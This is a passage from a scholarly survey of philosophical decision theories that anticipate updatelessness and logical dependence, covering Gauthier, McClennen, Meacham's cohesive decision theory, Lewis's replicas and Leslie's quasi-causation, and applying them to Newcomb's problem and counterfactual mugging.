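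Parfit could accept this calculation and still say that defection is rational whenever a constrained maximizer could get away with it. Gauthier went further and argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is best to have. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) summarises this as a claim about being disposed, under certain conditions, to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility.

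Parfit replied with an example in which you and another person are on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. The other person makes threats and carries them out, and hopes to enslave you by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. You protect yourself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. If a rational disposition makes the acts that follow from it rational, you should refuse, even though you will die.

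Gauthier at first accepted this. An updateless agent might also have to accept it, if its prior made such a lapse unlikely enough. But Gauthier later required the agent to have reason to believe, at the time of acting, that acquiring the disposition had made their life go better. The fatal threat removes that reason. Parfit answered that the disposition might already have saved your life once, in which case you would still have to keep the coconut under the revised rule.

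### The 1994 test

Gauthier (1994) returns to the problem in *Assure and Threaten* with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and a neighbour's a week later. Both would gain by helping each other, but the neighbour will help only if the farmer first gives a sincere assurance of help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida and has no reputation to protect. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer would be worse off for returning the help.

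Suppose the farmer believes that the burden of helping will be a sufficient reason not to help. Being rational, they then expect not to help, so they cannot sincerely promise to, and they harvest alone. To promise sincerely, they must believe that having promised will be the stronger reason when the time comes.

Parfit would tell the farmer to acquire a useful false belief about rationality. Gauthier thinks this wrongly treats acts like beliefs, whose truth doesn't depend on how we reason. He sees no similarly independent standard for single acts. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it selects. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it.

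Not every promise should bind, however, because people make foolish ones. Gauthier calls an act intentionally compatible with an earlier act if you could have performed the earlier one while intending the later. Having sincerely promised to help, for instance, you can't have been intending not to. The test then works as follows:

1. Check whether any option is incompatible with something you did earlier. If not, choose the act with the best expected consequences from now on.
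2. If one is, work out how well your life would go if you chose the best of the compatible options.
3. Work out how well it would have gone if you had never made any such commitment.
4. If keeping the commitment is at least as good as never having made one, keep it. If it is worse, do whatever is best now.

The comparison is with having made no commitment, not with having made the best one. If you offer $100 for something that is worth that much to you, you should still pay it even if the owner would have sold for $50. But you should break a promise to meet someone if, when you made it, you forgot that you needed the time to prepare for an important interview, because you would have been better off without the promise.

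On this test the traveller pays for the lift, since being home and poorer is better than being stranded. Gauthier also tells you to drink the toxin, because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. Wolfgang Spohn later defended drinking too, by revising causal decision theory. Threats usually fail the test, because carrying out a threat that didn't work leaves you worse off than if you had never made it.

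Gauthier then adds chance to the farming story. Without help, the farmer gets 5 and the neighbour 9. If the neighbour helps and the farmer returns the help, the neighbour gets 10, while the farmer gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the farmer breaks the promise, the farmer gets 10 and the neighbour 0.

Before the farmer's luck is known, exchanging help is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to the farmer, more than the 5 from working alone. But if luck is bad, keeping the promise gives 0, and the farmer would have been better off never making it. So under the test, an unlucky farmer should break the promise. The neighbour can foresee this and expects only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 from helping, less than the 9 from refusing. The neighbour therefore refuses, and both lose a worthwhile exchange.

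Gauthier considers an obvious repair, letting the earlier deliberation govern the later one. The unlucky farmer would ask whether promising was rational given what they knew when they promised. If it was, they should keep the promise even though they now know it turned out badly. Gauthier had defended this view in earlier papers, including one from 1984 on nuclear deterrence, but he gives it up in 1994. He now argues that someone who carries out a failed threat acts "in direct disregard of this new knowledge" that making the threat was a mistake.

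The revised account allows some exceptions through policies. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating when competitors cut prices. Retaliation may lose money on one occasion, but it remains rational if the policy as a whole leaves the firm better off than it would be without one. Gauthier still rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out one failed threat would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain.

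### Bratman and Fisher

Michael Bratman gives plans a more modest role. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) summarises Bratman's view that intentions control conduct, shape further planning, and tend to persist without reconsideration, though they remain open to it if relevant new information arrives. This is sensible for people with limited time to think, because a plan saves them from settling the same question repeatedly.

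*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) refers to a further "No-Regret" condition that Bratman uses to explain the stability of intentions. Roughly, you should keep to a plan if, at the end, you will be glad you did and would have regretted giving it up. In the Monday-to-Wednesday example, the person who waits is glad to have $15 on Wednesday instead of $10, so they should resist temptation on Tuesday. Someone who drinks the toxin will look back on a day of illness they could have avoided while keeping the million, so Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin.

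Justin Fisher's manuscript *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* stays closer to Gauthier's 1986 view. Fisher finds faults in Gauthier's formulation and develops the approach into a general rival to CDT, in which the rationality of an act depends on how good it is to be disposed to act that way. The theory does not require a promise or a plan, because someone can have a disposition without having thought about the situation. It resembles FDT closely enough that a later critic faulted Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for citing neither Gauthier nor Fisher.

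### The authority of a past plan

Critics of resolute choice ask why a plan made yesterday should give an agent a reason to act today. In *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a volume of essays for Gauthier, the editors Morris and Ripstein state the objection as the claim that the past cannot give grounds for preferring a present option. The effects of having planned are already part of the situation. If keeping to the plan has no further benefits, an agent who can freely abandon it seems to have no reason to carry it out.

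Howard Sobel compared Gauthier's view to magic. Suppose someone will give you a nickel if you now intend to hand them a red pencil in five minutes, whether or not you then do so. Before you form the intention, you have no reason to hand over the pencil. If intending to do it makes the act rational, you have apparently created a reason out of nothing. Sobel allowed that a person might make an irrevocable decision, the mental equivalent of handcuffing oneself to a stove. Mintoff replies that such a person has lost the ability to do otherwise, which is different from intending to do something. If you paid Omega because you were unable to refuse, that would not show that paying was a rational choice.

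Bratman raised a related worry, known as bootstrapping, that a bad decision could become a good one merely because you made it. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, tries to give past decisions some authority without this result. On Ferrero's account, a decision gives you a reason to act without deliberating again, but only if you are justified in believing that you would reach the same conclusion. This explains why people normally carry out their plans, but it does not support keeping a plan that you would reject if you reconsidered it.

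McClennen first replies that the objection assumes separability, the condition that the resolute chooser rejects. He then argues on practical grounds. Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, explains that he wants a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent carries it out. The impatient person's plan meets this standard, because waiting for the $15 is better than the sophisticated chooser's $5.50 whether the person compares them on Monday (6 to 5.5) or on Tuesday (7.5 to 5.5). The person's successive selves are like two people who both gain by cooperating, although on Tuesday taking the $10 would be better still.

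Gauthier replies that the critic's standard is self-defeating. If you want your life to go well, and judging each act by its future consequences prevents you from making a profitable agreement, you have a reason to deliberate differently.

Parfit accepts that deliberating differently may benefit people but denies that this makes the resulting acts rational. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier had defended his theory by appealing to the standard theory of self-interest, on which people should adopt his theory because doing so will benefit them. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection to this argument. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, since the two conflict. If the standard theory is false, what it implies people should believe proves nothing. Gauthier later stopped relying on the standard theory, but Parfit still objects that believing a theory can be beneficial even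 if the theory is false. For example, a demon could reward people for believing that rational people must wear pink bow ties. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy likewise argues that the rationality of intending to drink the toxin does not make drinking it rational.

### Applying the theories to counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging is harder for these theories than the toxin puzzle or the hitchhiker case. The traveller who pays the driver has already received a lift, and the person who drinks the toxin already has a million dollars, but an agent whom Omega asks for $100 after tails never receives anything. Most of the theories date from before Nesov's post, so the verdicts below come from applying their stated rules to the case. "Planned" means the agent heard about the game before the toss and decided to pay. In the other version, the agent first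 hears of it after tails, as Nesov stipulates.

| View | Planned before the toss | First hears after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Refusing is rational, though becoming a payer was too | Refuse |
| McClennen's formal conditions | Pay | Pay only if a hypothetical plan counts |
| McClennen's practical defence | No support for paying | No support for paying |
| Gauthier before 1994 | Pay | No earlier deliberation to follow |
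| Gauthier in 1994 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bratman | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fisher, if dispositions are judged by the odds before the toss | Pay | Pay |

Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the agent refuses to pay, because keeping to the plan would leave them $100 poorer than if they had made no commitment. Knowing this, a rational agent can't sincerely intend to pay before the toss either, and so misses out on a gamble worth $4,950 on average, as the farmer missed out on the exchange of help.

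An agent with a general policy of accepting such gambles, who had already won $10,000 on an earlier one, could pay the $100 and still be better off than with no policy. But that justification depends on an actual past gain, and Nesov's agent has none. A later proposal to repair Gauthier's approach counts a chance of benefit as a benefit. The 50% chance of $10,000 would then be worth $5,000 to the agent even after tails, and paying would pass the test. This restores the prior weight on heads that updating on tails removes.

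Bratman's agent refuses for a related reason. After paying, they would look back and see only a loss of $100. They also have new information, since they now know how the coin landed. Even if the result isn't unexpected, because the original plan already allowed for tails, the no-regret condition doesn't support keeping to the plan.

McClennen's decision trees attach outcomes to the path the agent takes, but the prize on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. If we attach outcomes to whole plans instead, the coincidence condition implies that the agent should plan to pay, because someone making one binding choice before the toss would choose that plan. Dynamic consistency then requires the agent to accept paying after tails. But McClennen's practical defence does not extend this far, because only the earlier self can defend the plan. Before the toss it is worth $4,950 more than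 refusing, and after tails it is worth $100 less.

McClennen's theory may also cover the version without an earlier plan. Piper points to a footnote in the 1990 book that leaves open the possibility that an agent who never made a resolution may still consider what they would have resolved if they had thought about the matter earlier. If this hypothetical resolution is binding, the agent pays even when they first hear of the game after tails. McClennen resisted separating resolute choice from its practical basis, whereas Piper argues for separating them and treats resolute choice as a law of rationality. The idea of a hypothetical resolution is close to Dai's use of the prior and to Christopher Meacham's rule, which needs no earlier plan.

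McClennen and the earlier Gauthier come closest on the four grades of anticipation, because each stated a rule that matches much of updatelessness. McClennen's rule is more permissive, since it specifies how an agent's initial evaluation of a plan should constrain later choices but does not require the agent to rank plans by expected utility. Gauthier's earlier rule explicitly required the agent to keep using the estimates they had when they committed themselves. He gave it up because it disregards later evidence, which is what makes Dai's theory updateless. Fisher's theory also reaches the grade of a shared rule if it judges dispositions by the odds before the toss. Gauthier's 1994 view gives the same verdict as Dai's theory about the traveller but not about Nesov's case. Parfit and Bratman reach none of the grades on Nesov's case, although Parfit agrees about which disposition would have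 been best to have before the toss.

None of them used logical dependence. The driver reads a face and the billionaire uses a brain scanner, so the effects of having a disposition are ordinary causal effects. This helps explain why the objection from past plans was so hard to answer. Parfit could say that the disposition brings the benefit, and that the acts that leave the agent worse off are only its "unwelcome side-effects". That separation is plausible in the toxin puzzle, because the scanner checks for an intention and the billionaire does not care whether anyone drinks. Omega, however, forecasts the act itself. If the same computation produces both the forecast and the act, the agent cannot treat payment as a side effect that they could remove while the forecast stayed the same.

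## Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a rule on which an agent follows the strategy that ranks highest by its initial credences. The rule applies even to an agent who first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed, and so has no earlier resolution to keep. It is the closest academic statement of updatelessness. Meacham arrived at it while replying to a defence of standard decision theory that concerned infinite sequences of choices, not predictors.

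### Satan's Apple

The defence comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), which *Mind* published in 2004. In the paper's Satan's Apple case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on). He offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, all within two minutes. Each slice gives Eve utility equal to its size. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, and the expulsion has a utility of −10.

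Eve believes that her choice about one slice has no bearing on the others. When Satan offers the first slice, she reasons that, whatever she does now, she will lose Eden if she accepts infinitely many of the others and keep it if she accepts only finitely many. The slice adds 1/2 either way, so she takes it. She reasons the same way about every later slice, so she eats the whole apple and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have ended with 0 if she had refused every slice, and with almost 1 if she had stopped after 100.

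Both CDT and EDT lead Eve to this result, and she can foresee it. She cannot work backwards from the last choice, as she could in a finite problem, because there is no last slice.

Arntzenius and colleagues considered and rejected adding norms that apply to whole sequences of choices. They argued that such norms would have no motivational force, because people face particular decisions at particular times, and that an agent whose every choice is rational is "beyond rational reproach". They attributed Eve's trouble to her inability to bind herself, meaning to fix her future choices irrevocably. If Satan let her bind herself when he offered the first slice, standard decision theory would allow her to settle on some large finite number of slices and stay in Eden.

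### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle. A counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues had not stated the principle outright, but they confirmed to Meacham that it captured their view.

Under the principle, some well-known problem cases would not count against EDT. One is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper had used to show that evidential decision theorists can end up poor too. An evidential decision theorist would commit to one-boxing before seeing the boxes if she could bind herself.

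Another is a betting case that Arntzenius published in 2008. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Betting on the Yankees is therefore worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 per game on average, and betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether you will win or lose it. If you hear that you will win, a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 instead of $1, and if you hear that you will lose, it loses $1 instead of $2. EDT therefore favours the Red Sox every time, for an expected loss of $7 over the series, while a causal decision theorist ignores the announcements and expects to gain $7. Here too, an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself beforehand would choose the Yankees.

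Binding does not help CDT in the same way. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the prediction before you were born, you cannot affect it by binding yourself, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with an earlier defence of CDT. In Death in Damascus, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death has used a reliable forecast of the man's choice to decide where to wait. As soon as the man settles on one city, he has reason to prefer the other, so CDT never gives him a stable answer. Some defenders of CDT replied that the instability disappears if he can let a chance device choose for him, which is called a mixed act. But if Death can't predict the device, the man now has a 50% chance of survival instead of almost none. Meacham objects that this is a different decision problem, and that a theory's success there does not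 excuse its failure in the original. Omniscience would help the man too, but nobody dismisses a theory's bad results on the grounds that they arise only for agents who are not omniscient.

Binding changes the problem in the same way, by giving the agent extra acts. Saying that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself means that she would have been fine in a different situation. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, is less convinced by the comparison. Schwarz thinks that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, and is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that they also need to be able to bind themselves.

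Meacham also grants that if no decision rule could keep Eve out of trouble without binding, her trouble would not be a fault in any particular rule. So to show that the faults are real, Meacham needs a rule that does better with the acts actually available to Eve.

### Whether a decision rule recommends itself

Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem. One can therefore apply a rule to that choice and see whether it recommends itself or a rival.

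In Meacham's precise version of the test, a rule recommends itself if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. A rule can harmlessly fail this test for an agent who expects to forget evidence, acquire different values or slip from the rule through weakness. Meacham sets these agents aside and finds that both standard theories still fail. Before seeing the transparent boxes, an evidential decision theorist ranks one-boxing above the strategy she will follow under EDT. A causal decision theorist who looks ahead to Satan's Apple would rather be someone who stops after 100 slices.

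Twenty-seven years before Dai's post, Skyrms had asked a question that shows how the best policy can differ from the best act. An updateless rule removes this difference by construction.

### Cohesive expected utility

Meacham's rule tells agents to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. It ranks strategies by their "cohesive expected utility":

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

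- CS is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an available act to every decision problem. A decision problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and options at the time.
- wᵢ is a possible world, and the sum runs over all of them.
- ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence in that world, supposing that the agent follows CS.
- iu(wᵢ) is the utility that the agent initially assigns to that world.

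The agent finds a strategy with the highest total and performs the act that strategy assigns to the present problem. The colon stands for supposition, which can be read as ordinary conditional credence, giving an evidential version of the theory, or causally, giving a causal version.

If the predictor in the transparent-box problem is right 99% of the time, then on the evidential reading, the strategy of taking one box whatever you see is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The strategy of always taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows the rule therefore leaves the $1,000 behind after seeing the million, and also does so when the predictor errs and the other box is empty. Meacham lists one-boxing in this problem among the rule's counterintuitive consequences.

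Meacham does not discuss counterfactual mugging, but the formula applies to it. Under the agent's initial credences, a strategy of paying after tails is still worth $4,950, as it was before the toss, and a strategy of refusing is worth nothing. The agent therefore pays, even if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. As in Dai's rule, the agent uses the result of the toss only to look up what its strategy prescribes.

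In a footnote, Meacham distinguishes his rule from the theories of McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman. The rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier plan. Like EDT and CDT, it only assigns acts to agents in decision problems.

In the same footnote, Meacham also answers people who had asked why it is reasonable to act on initial credences instead of current ones. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, Meacham replies, the objectors are assuming the theory they mean to defend. If they are asking why we should believe the cohesive rule, Meacham says we should believe it to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions. This is less justification than Dai's followers offer, since they say that the choice after tails affects the heads world. Meacham appeals to the rule's verdicts, some of which Meacham also finds counterintuitive.

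In the same footnote, Meacham considers which credences count as initial. They could be the first ones the agent ever had, but he sees no good reason to give those special authority. A more attractive option is the agent's "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence at all. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a third option, the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

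### The causal and evidential versions

The choice of reading makes a large difference. The table compares the two readings in several problems. In it, "starting point" means the moment the initial credences belong to.

| Problem | Evidential version | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, forecast after the starting point | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast before the starting point | One box | Both boxes |
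| Counterfactual mugging, forecast after the starting point | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, forecast before the starting point | Pay | Refuse |
| Smoking lesion | Don't smoke | Smoke |

Neither version always one-boxes, pays and smokes, as a theory that used logical dependence would. The causal version ignores any forecast made too early for the strategy to influence. The evidential version avoids this, but *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) points out that it fails in the smoking lesion problem, just as EDT does.

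Greene finds a further difficulty in the causal version. Someone with no evidence does not know the date, and so does not know whether the forecast has already happened. Let q be the initial credence that the forecast is still to come, and suppose the predictor is nearly perfect. A one-boxing strategy then gains about q × $1,000,000 by influencing the forecast, at a cost of $1,000, so it is better only if q is above 0.001. If the transparent box held more than $500,000, even a q of 0.5 would not be enough. It is hard to say what q should be for an agent with no evidence, and Greene thinks the advice should not depend on q.

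An earlier dissertation, Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013), proposes a repair called inceptive maximization, under which agents should follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning. Greene favours the beginning of everything over the beginning of the agent's life, because it seems arbitrary to treat a forecast made just before birth differently from one made just after.

An example with two predictors shows why the plan must be judged from so far back. Someone will offer you $1,000. Before the offer, one predictor gives you $1 billion if it forecasts that you will accept, and later a second gives you $1 million if it forecasts that you will refuse. Each is right 90% of the time. If you judge the plan between the two forecasts, refusing adds $900,000 on average and accepting adds $101,000. If you judge it before both, accepting is worth about $900 million on average and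 refusing about $101 million.

Under inceptive maximization, the agent judges which plan would have been best at an earlier time, but may still use some information learned later, such as the fact that a predictor was unreliable. This makes the theory less clearly updateless than Meacham's. In counterfactual mugging, its answer depends on whether the agent may also use the fact that the coin landed tails.

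### Strategies for every possible agent

The footnote ends with a proposal that goes beyond updatelessness. Cohesive decision theory coordinates one person's acts at different times, and Meacham remarks that one might want similar coordination between different people. A global comprehensive strategy (GCS) assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. Its value is

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) × Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) × u(wⱼ)

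Here oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, meaning the credences that anyone without evidence ought to have. The term cr(oupᵢ) is the agent's current credence that this candidate is the right one, and u is the agent's current utility function. Each agent performs the act that the highest-ranking global strategy assigns to them. Using an objective prior avoids choosing one person's credences as the standard for everyone.

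The agents need no causal contact, since each can work out the same ranking alone if they share the same values and credences. Suppose two people who care only about their combined payoff face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Mutual cooperation gives a total of 4, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2. Under the global rule, both should cooperate, even if they have never met.

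Selfish agents do worse. Each one's best global strategy is to defect while the other cooperates, which gives the defector 3, so both defect and get 1. If the two are exact copies, a theorist could exclude any strategy on which they act differently, and mutual cooperation would then come out best. But the justification would be that the same computation determines both acts, and Meacham does not say this. The proposal thus lets agents coordinate without causal influence but does not include logical dependence. On the four grades of anticipation, Meacham states the same rule as Dai for updatelessness and is one step short of combining it with logical dependence.

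### Dates and later discussion

The rule also appears in Meacham's draft of *Binding and Its Consequences*, dated 20 May 2009, under the name "committal decision theory". Dai posted on 13 August that year, so Meacham did not take updatelessness from Dai. The draft already ranks whole strategies, which Dai did not do until February 2010.

The global version is harder to date. It is not in the May draft, so Meacham added it between then and publication in 2010, possibly after Dai's post. The published paper cites nothing from LessWrong, and its acknowledgements mention philosophers and audiences at two academic meetings, so there is no sign that the idea came from Dai.

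Meacham never adopted the theory. He offers it as a counterexample to the claim that every decision rule leads to disaster for agents who cannot bind themselves to future choices, and concludes that some form of standard decision theory may still be the most plausible. Later interest has been modest. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 30 citations of the paper.

Greene has done most to develop the approach. In the 2018 paper, Greene groups Meacham's theory with Gauthier's and McClennen's as "success-first" theories, which tie rationality to how well agents fare. Greene compares decision theory to a drug trial, where the result depends on what the researcher varies. If we vary only the act in Newcomb's problem and hold the forecast fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's decision theory and let the forecast respond, theories that recommend one-boxing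 do better. Greene considers none of the existing success-first theories fully satisfactory, but suggests that FDT might solve the problem about dates because it does not rely on causation and time. The paper appeared in an academic volume and discussed Meacham's rule alongside related theories from LessWrong.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) also discuss cohesive decision theory alongside FDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. David Lewis had accused evidential decision theorists of "managing the news", that is, of acting to get good signs rather than good results. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that one-boxing doesn't prove this charge, since cohesive decision theory recommends it for a different reason, namely that you would have wanted to bind yourself to one-boxing at the start of your life, before any prediction was made. This defence fits the causal version best, because the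 evidential version still ranks strategies by how good the news of following them would be.

Schwarz objects to the whole family of theories, including Fisher's and FDT, with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon fills the opaque box only if it detects that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone facing this demon should take both boxes, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is less likely or less fair than the original predictor, so he sees no reason to expect one-boxers to do better overall. A reader replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons of this kind are rare.

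Cohesive decision theory can take both Newcomb's problem and the revenge case into account. With perfect forecasts, a disposition to one-box gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in the revenge case. If the agent initially considers the two cases equally likely, the theory recommends two-boxing by a small margin. It recommends one-boxing only if Newcomb's problem is at least about 0.1% more likely than the revenge case.

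## Dependence without causation between agents, copies and predictors

Under Meacham's rule, agents act on the policy that was best by their initial beliefs, but the rule doesn't explain how a choice could matter to something it does not cause. Other authors had been working on that question since the 1960s, mostly through the prisoner's dilemma.

### Symmetry and superrationality

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players should cooperate because the game is the same for both. If there is one rational choice, both will make it, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so both prefer mutual cooperation.

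Lawrence Davis and Roy Sorensen later gave similar arguments. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Wolfgang Spohn accepts the conclusion but thinks this kind of argument reaches it too quickly. Two players who both defect also make the same choice, and standard game theory already holds that rational players will both defect. Symmetry excludes only the outcomes in which the players act differently, so the argument still needs a theory of rationality on which one player can choose between the two outcomes that remain.

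The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced "superrational" players in *Scientific American* in 1983. They assume that sound reasoning will lead all of them to the same answer, so each picks the answer that is best if everyone gives it. Hofstadter asked twenty friends to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that would count against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector matched with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Universal cooperation would have earned each player $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

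Hofstadter's argument applies only when all the players are superrational and know that they all are. His friends clearly did not meet this condition. Among such players, each choice depends on the others because the same reasoning produces all of them. This is very close to logical dependence, but Hofstadter describes people who think alike rather than several instances of one computation.

### Lewis's replicas

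Nozick's 1969 essay on Newcomb's problem described a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, called the dilemma a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two are the same problem.

Lewis gives each prisoner a transparent box containing $1,000, which they may take or leave. Each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000. Lewis then removes what he considers inessential from Newcomb's problem:

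1. The prediction need not come before the choice. It only has to be causally independent of it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result could justify one.
3. The best process of this kind is a simulation, in which a replica of you faces a replica of your problem.
4. Another person in your position is a replica too, though usually a rough one.

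The other prisoner can therefore take the predictor's place, and even a rough replica of you can be accurate enough. Suppose you think the other prisoner will match you with probability a if you take the $1,000, and with probability b if you leave it. By the evidential formula, leaving it is worth $1,000,000b and taking it is worth $1,000,000(1 − a) + $1,000. Leaving it is better whenever the average of a and b is above 0.5005.

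Lewis nevertheless takes the $1,000, however alike the prisoners are, because his choice has no effect on whether the other prisoner provides the million, and taking the $1,000 leaves him $1,000 richer either way. For Lewis, a replica's choice is only evidence about one's own. He also points out that two people can be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality, so their similarity does not show that cooperating is rational.

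Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that the identity between the two problems holds for only some cases of each. Lewis's account of replicas is still an important precedent for Dai, who described copies and predictors in much the same way thirty years later but drew a conclusion that Lewis had rejected. For Lewis, a replica can be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, as long as its workings correspond to the agent's.

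### Backtracking conditionals

Some causal decision theorists evaluate an act by asking what would happen if the agent performed it. On Robert Stalnaker's account of such conditionals, we consider the possible world where the agent performs the act but that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on which differences we treat as small.

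Suppose you are about to take both boxes and the opaque one is empty. In one possible world where you take only the opaque box, the past is the same as in the actual world, so the box is still empty and the predictor has made a rare mistake. In another, the predictor is right as usual, so you find the million.

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, used the second kind of comparison to defend one-boxing. This comparison gives a "backtracking" conditional, which runs from the act back to the earlier conditions that would have led to it, and then forward to those conditions' other effects. If you were to take one box, you would have been a different sort of person yesterday, and the predictor would have noticed. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is then worth almost $1,000,000 and two-boxing little more than $1,000.

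In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that this reading is available when the predictor is highly reliable. The ordinary reading, on which you would get an empty box, is also available and becomes much more natural as the predictor becomes less reliable. Each conditional can be true on its own reading, so grammar can't determine which one should guide a choice.

Horgan bases the dependence on a conditional that rests on the predictor's reliability, whatever its source. This makes it hard to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion, where one could also say that if you were not going to smoke, you would probably not have had the lesion. An agent who relied on every conditional of this kind would give up smoking for no benefit.

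### Leslie's doubles

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, develops Lewis's remarks about replicas into an argument against Lewis. In the paper's thought experiment, you cross a plain and come to what looks like a gigantic mirror. You push against it and feel flesh. The universe turns out to be symmetric and deterministic, and the figure in front of you is your exact double.

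If you throw a stone at a bird, your double throws one at another bird. You don't cause the second throw, because your double's arm does, but you can make certain it happens by throwing your own stone. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation". He means it to be stronger than evidence, because if you threw, your double would throw. Your double also quasi-causes your throw.

In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is Professor Laplace, who runs a computer model of you at high speed. Your choice quasi-causes the model's earlier choice, which causes the professor to fill the box or leave it empty. Leslie takes one box, and he cooperates with the model when the professor sets up a prisoner's dilemma.

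Leslie argues that Lewis wrongly treats the two choices as disconnected. In Leslie's example, an actor watches you and tries to press whichever button you press, but sometimes fails. In a table of the four possible outcomes, defecting still seems better whatever the actor does, but that would be a foolish reason to defect. A causal decision theorist can agree, because you influence the actor, but deny that the same applies to a replica. Leslie replies that quasi-causation guarantees results just as well. They disagree about whether that guarantee is enough without causal influence, and Leslie relies mainly on vivid stories to persuade readers that it is.

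Leslie counts a correlation between people's behaviour as quasi-causation only when the similar behaviour comes from similar natures. If one person swallows twenty aspirins as a cure and another swallows twenty hoping to die, their acts match by accident. Leslie also considers identical twins with a gene that causes both smoking and a terrible disease. If you are one of the twins and you smoke, you may quasi-cause your twin to smoke, but you do not quasi-cause either of you to have the gene or the disease.

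These judgements agree with FDT about predictors, copies and the smoking lesion, and Leslie published them eighteen years before Dai's post. Leslie's reasoning is also close to FDT's, since Leslie looks for something inside both agents that produces both acts. But Leslie's relation is much looser than a shared computation, and can hold between two marbles that bounce alike or between people with broadly similar habits. Leslie suggests that a Democrat who gets out of bed to vote may quasi-cause hundreds of others to do the same, including some Republicans. Leslie leaves it to psychology to measure how strong such connections are.

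### Spohn's decision nodes

Leslie asks causal decision theorists to accept a second relation alongside causation, whereas Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to justify one-boxing with ordinary causation alone. Spohn had defended two-boxing since the 1970s, in little-noticed German work, and presented a first version of the new argument in 2003. He had come to find it absurd that a rational person would collect $100,000 across a hundred daily rounds of Newcomb's problem when they could have had $100 million.

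Spohn represents a decision problem as a graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. An action node represents what the agent does, such as taking one box. A decision node represents the state that leads to the act, namely the agent's beliefs, desires and resulting intention. All other variables are occurrence nodes. Spohn thinks many authors have overlooked a solution because they use "decision node" for the act itself.

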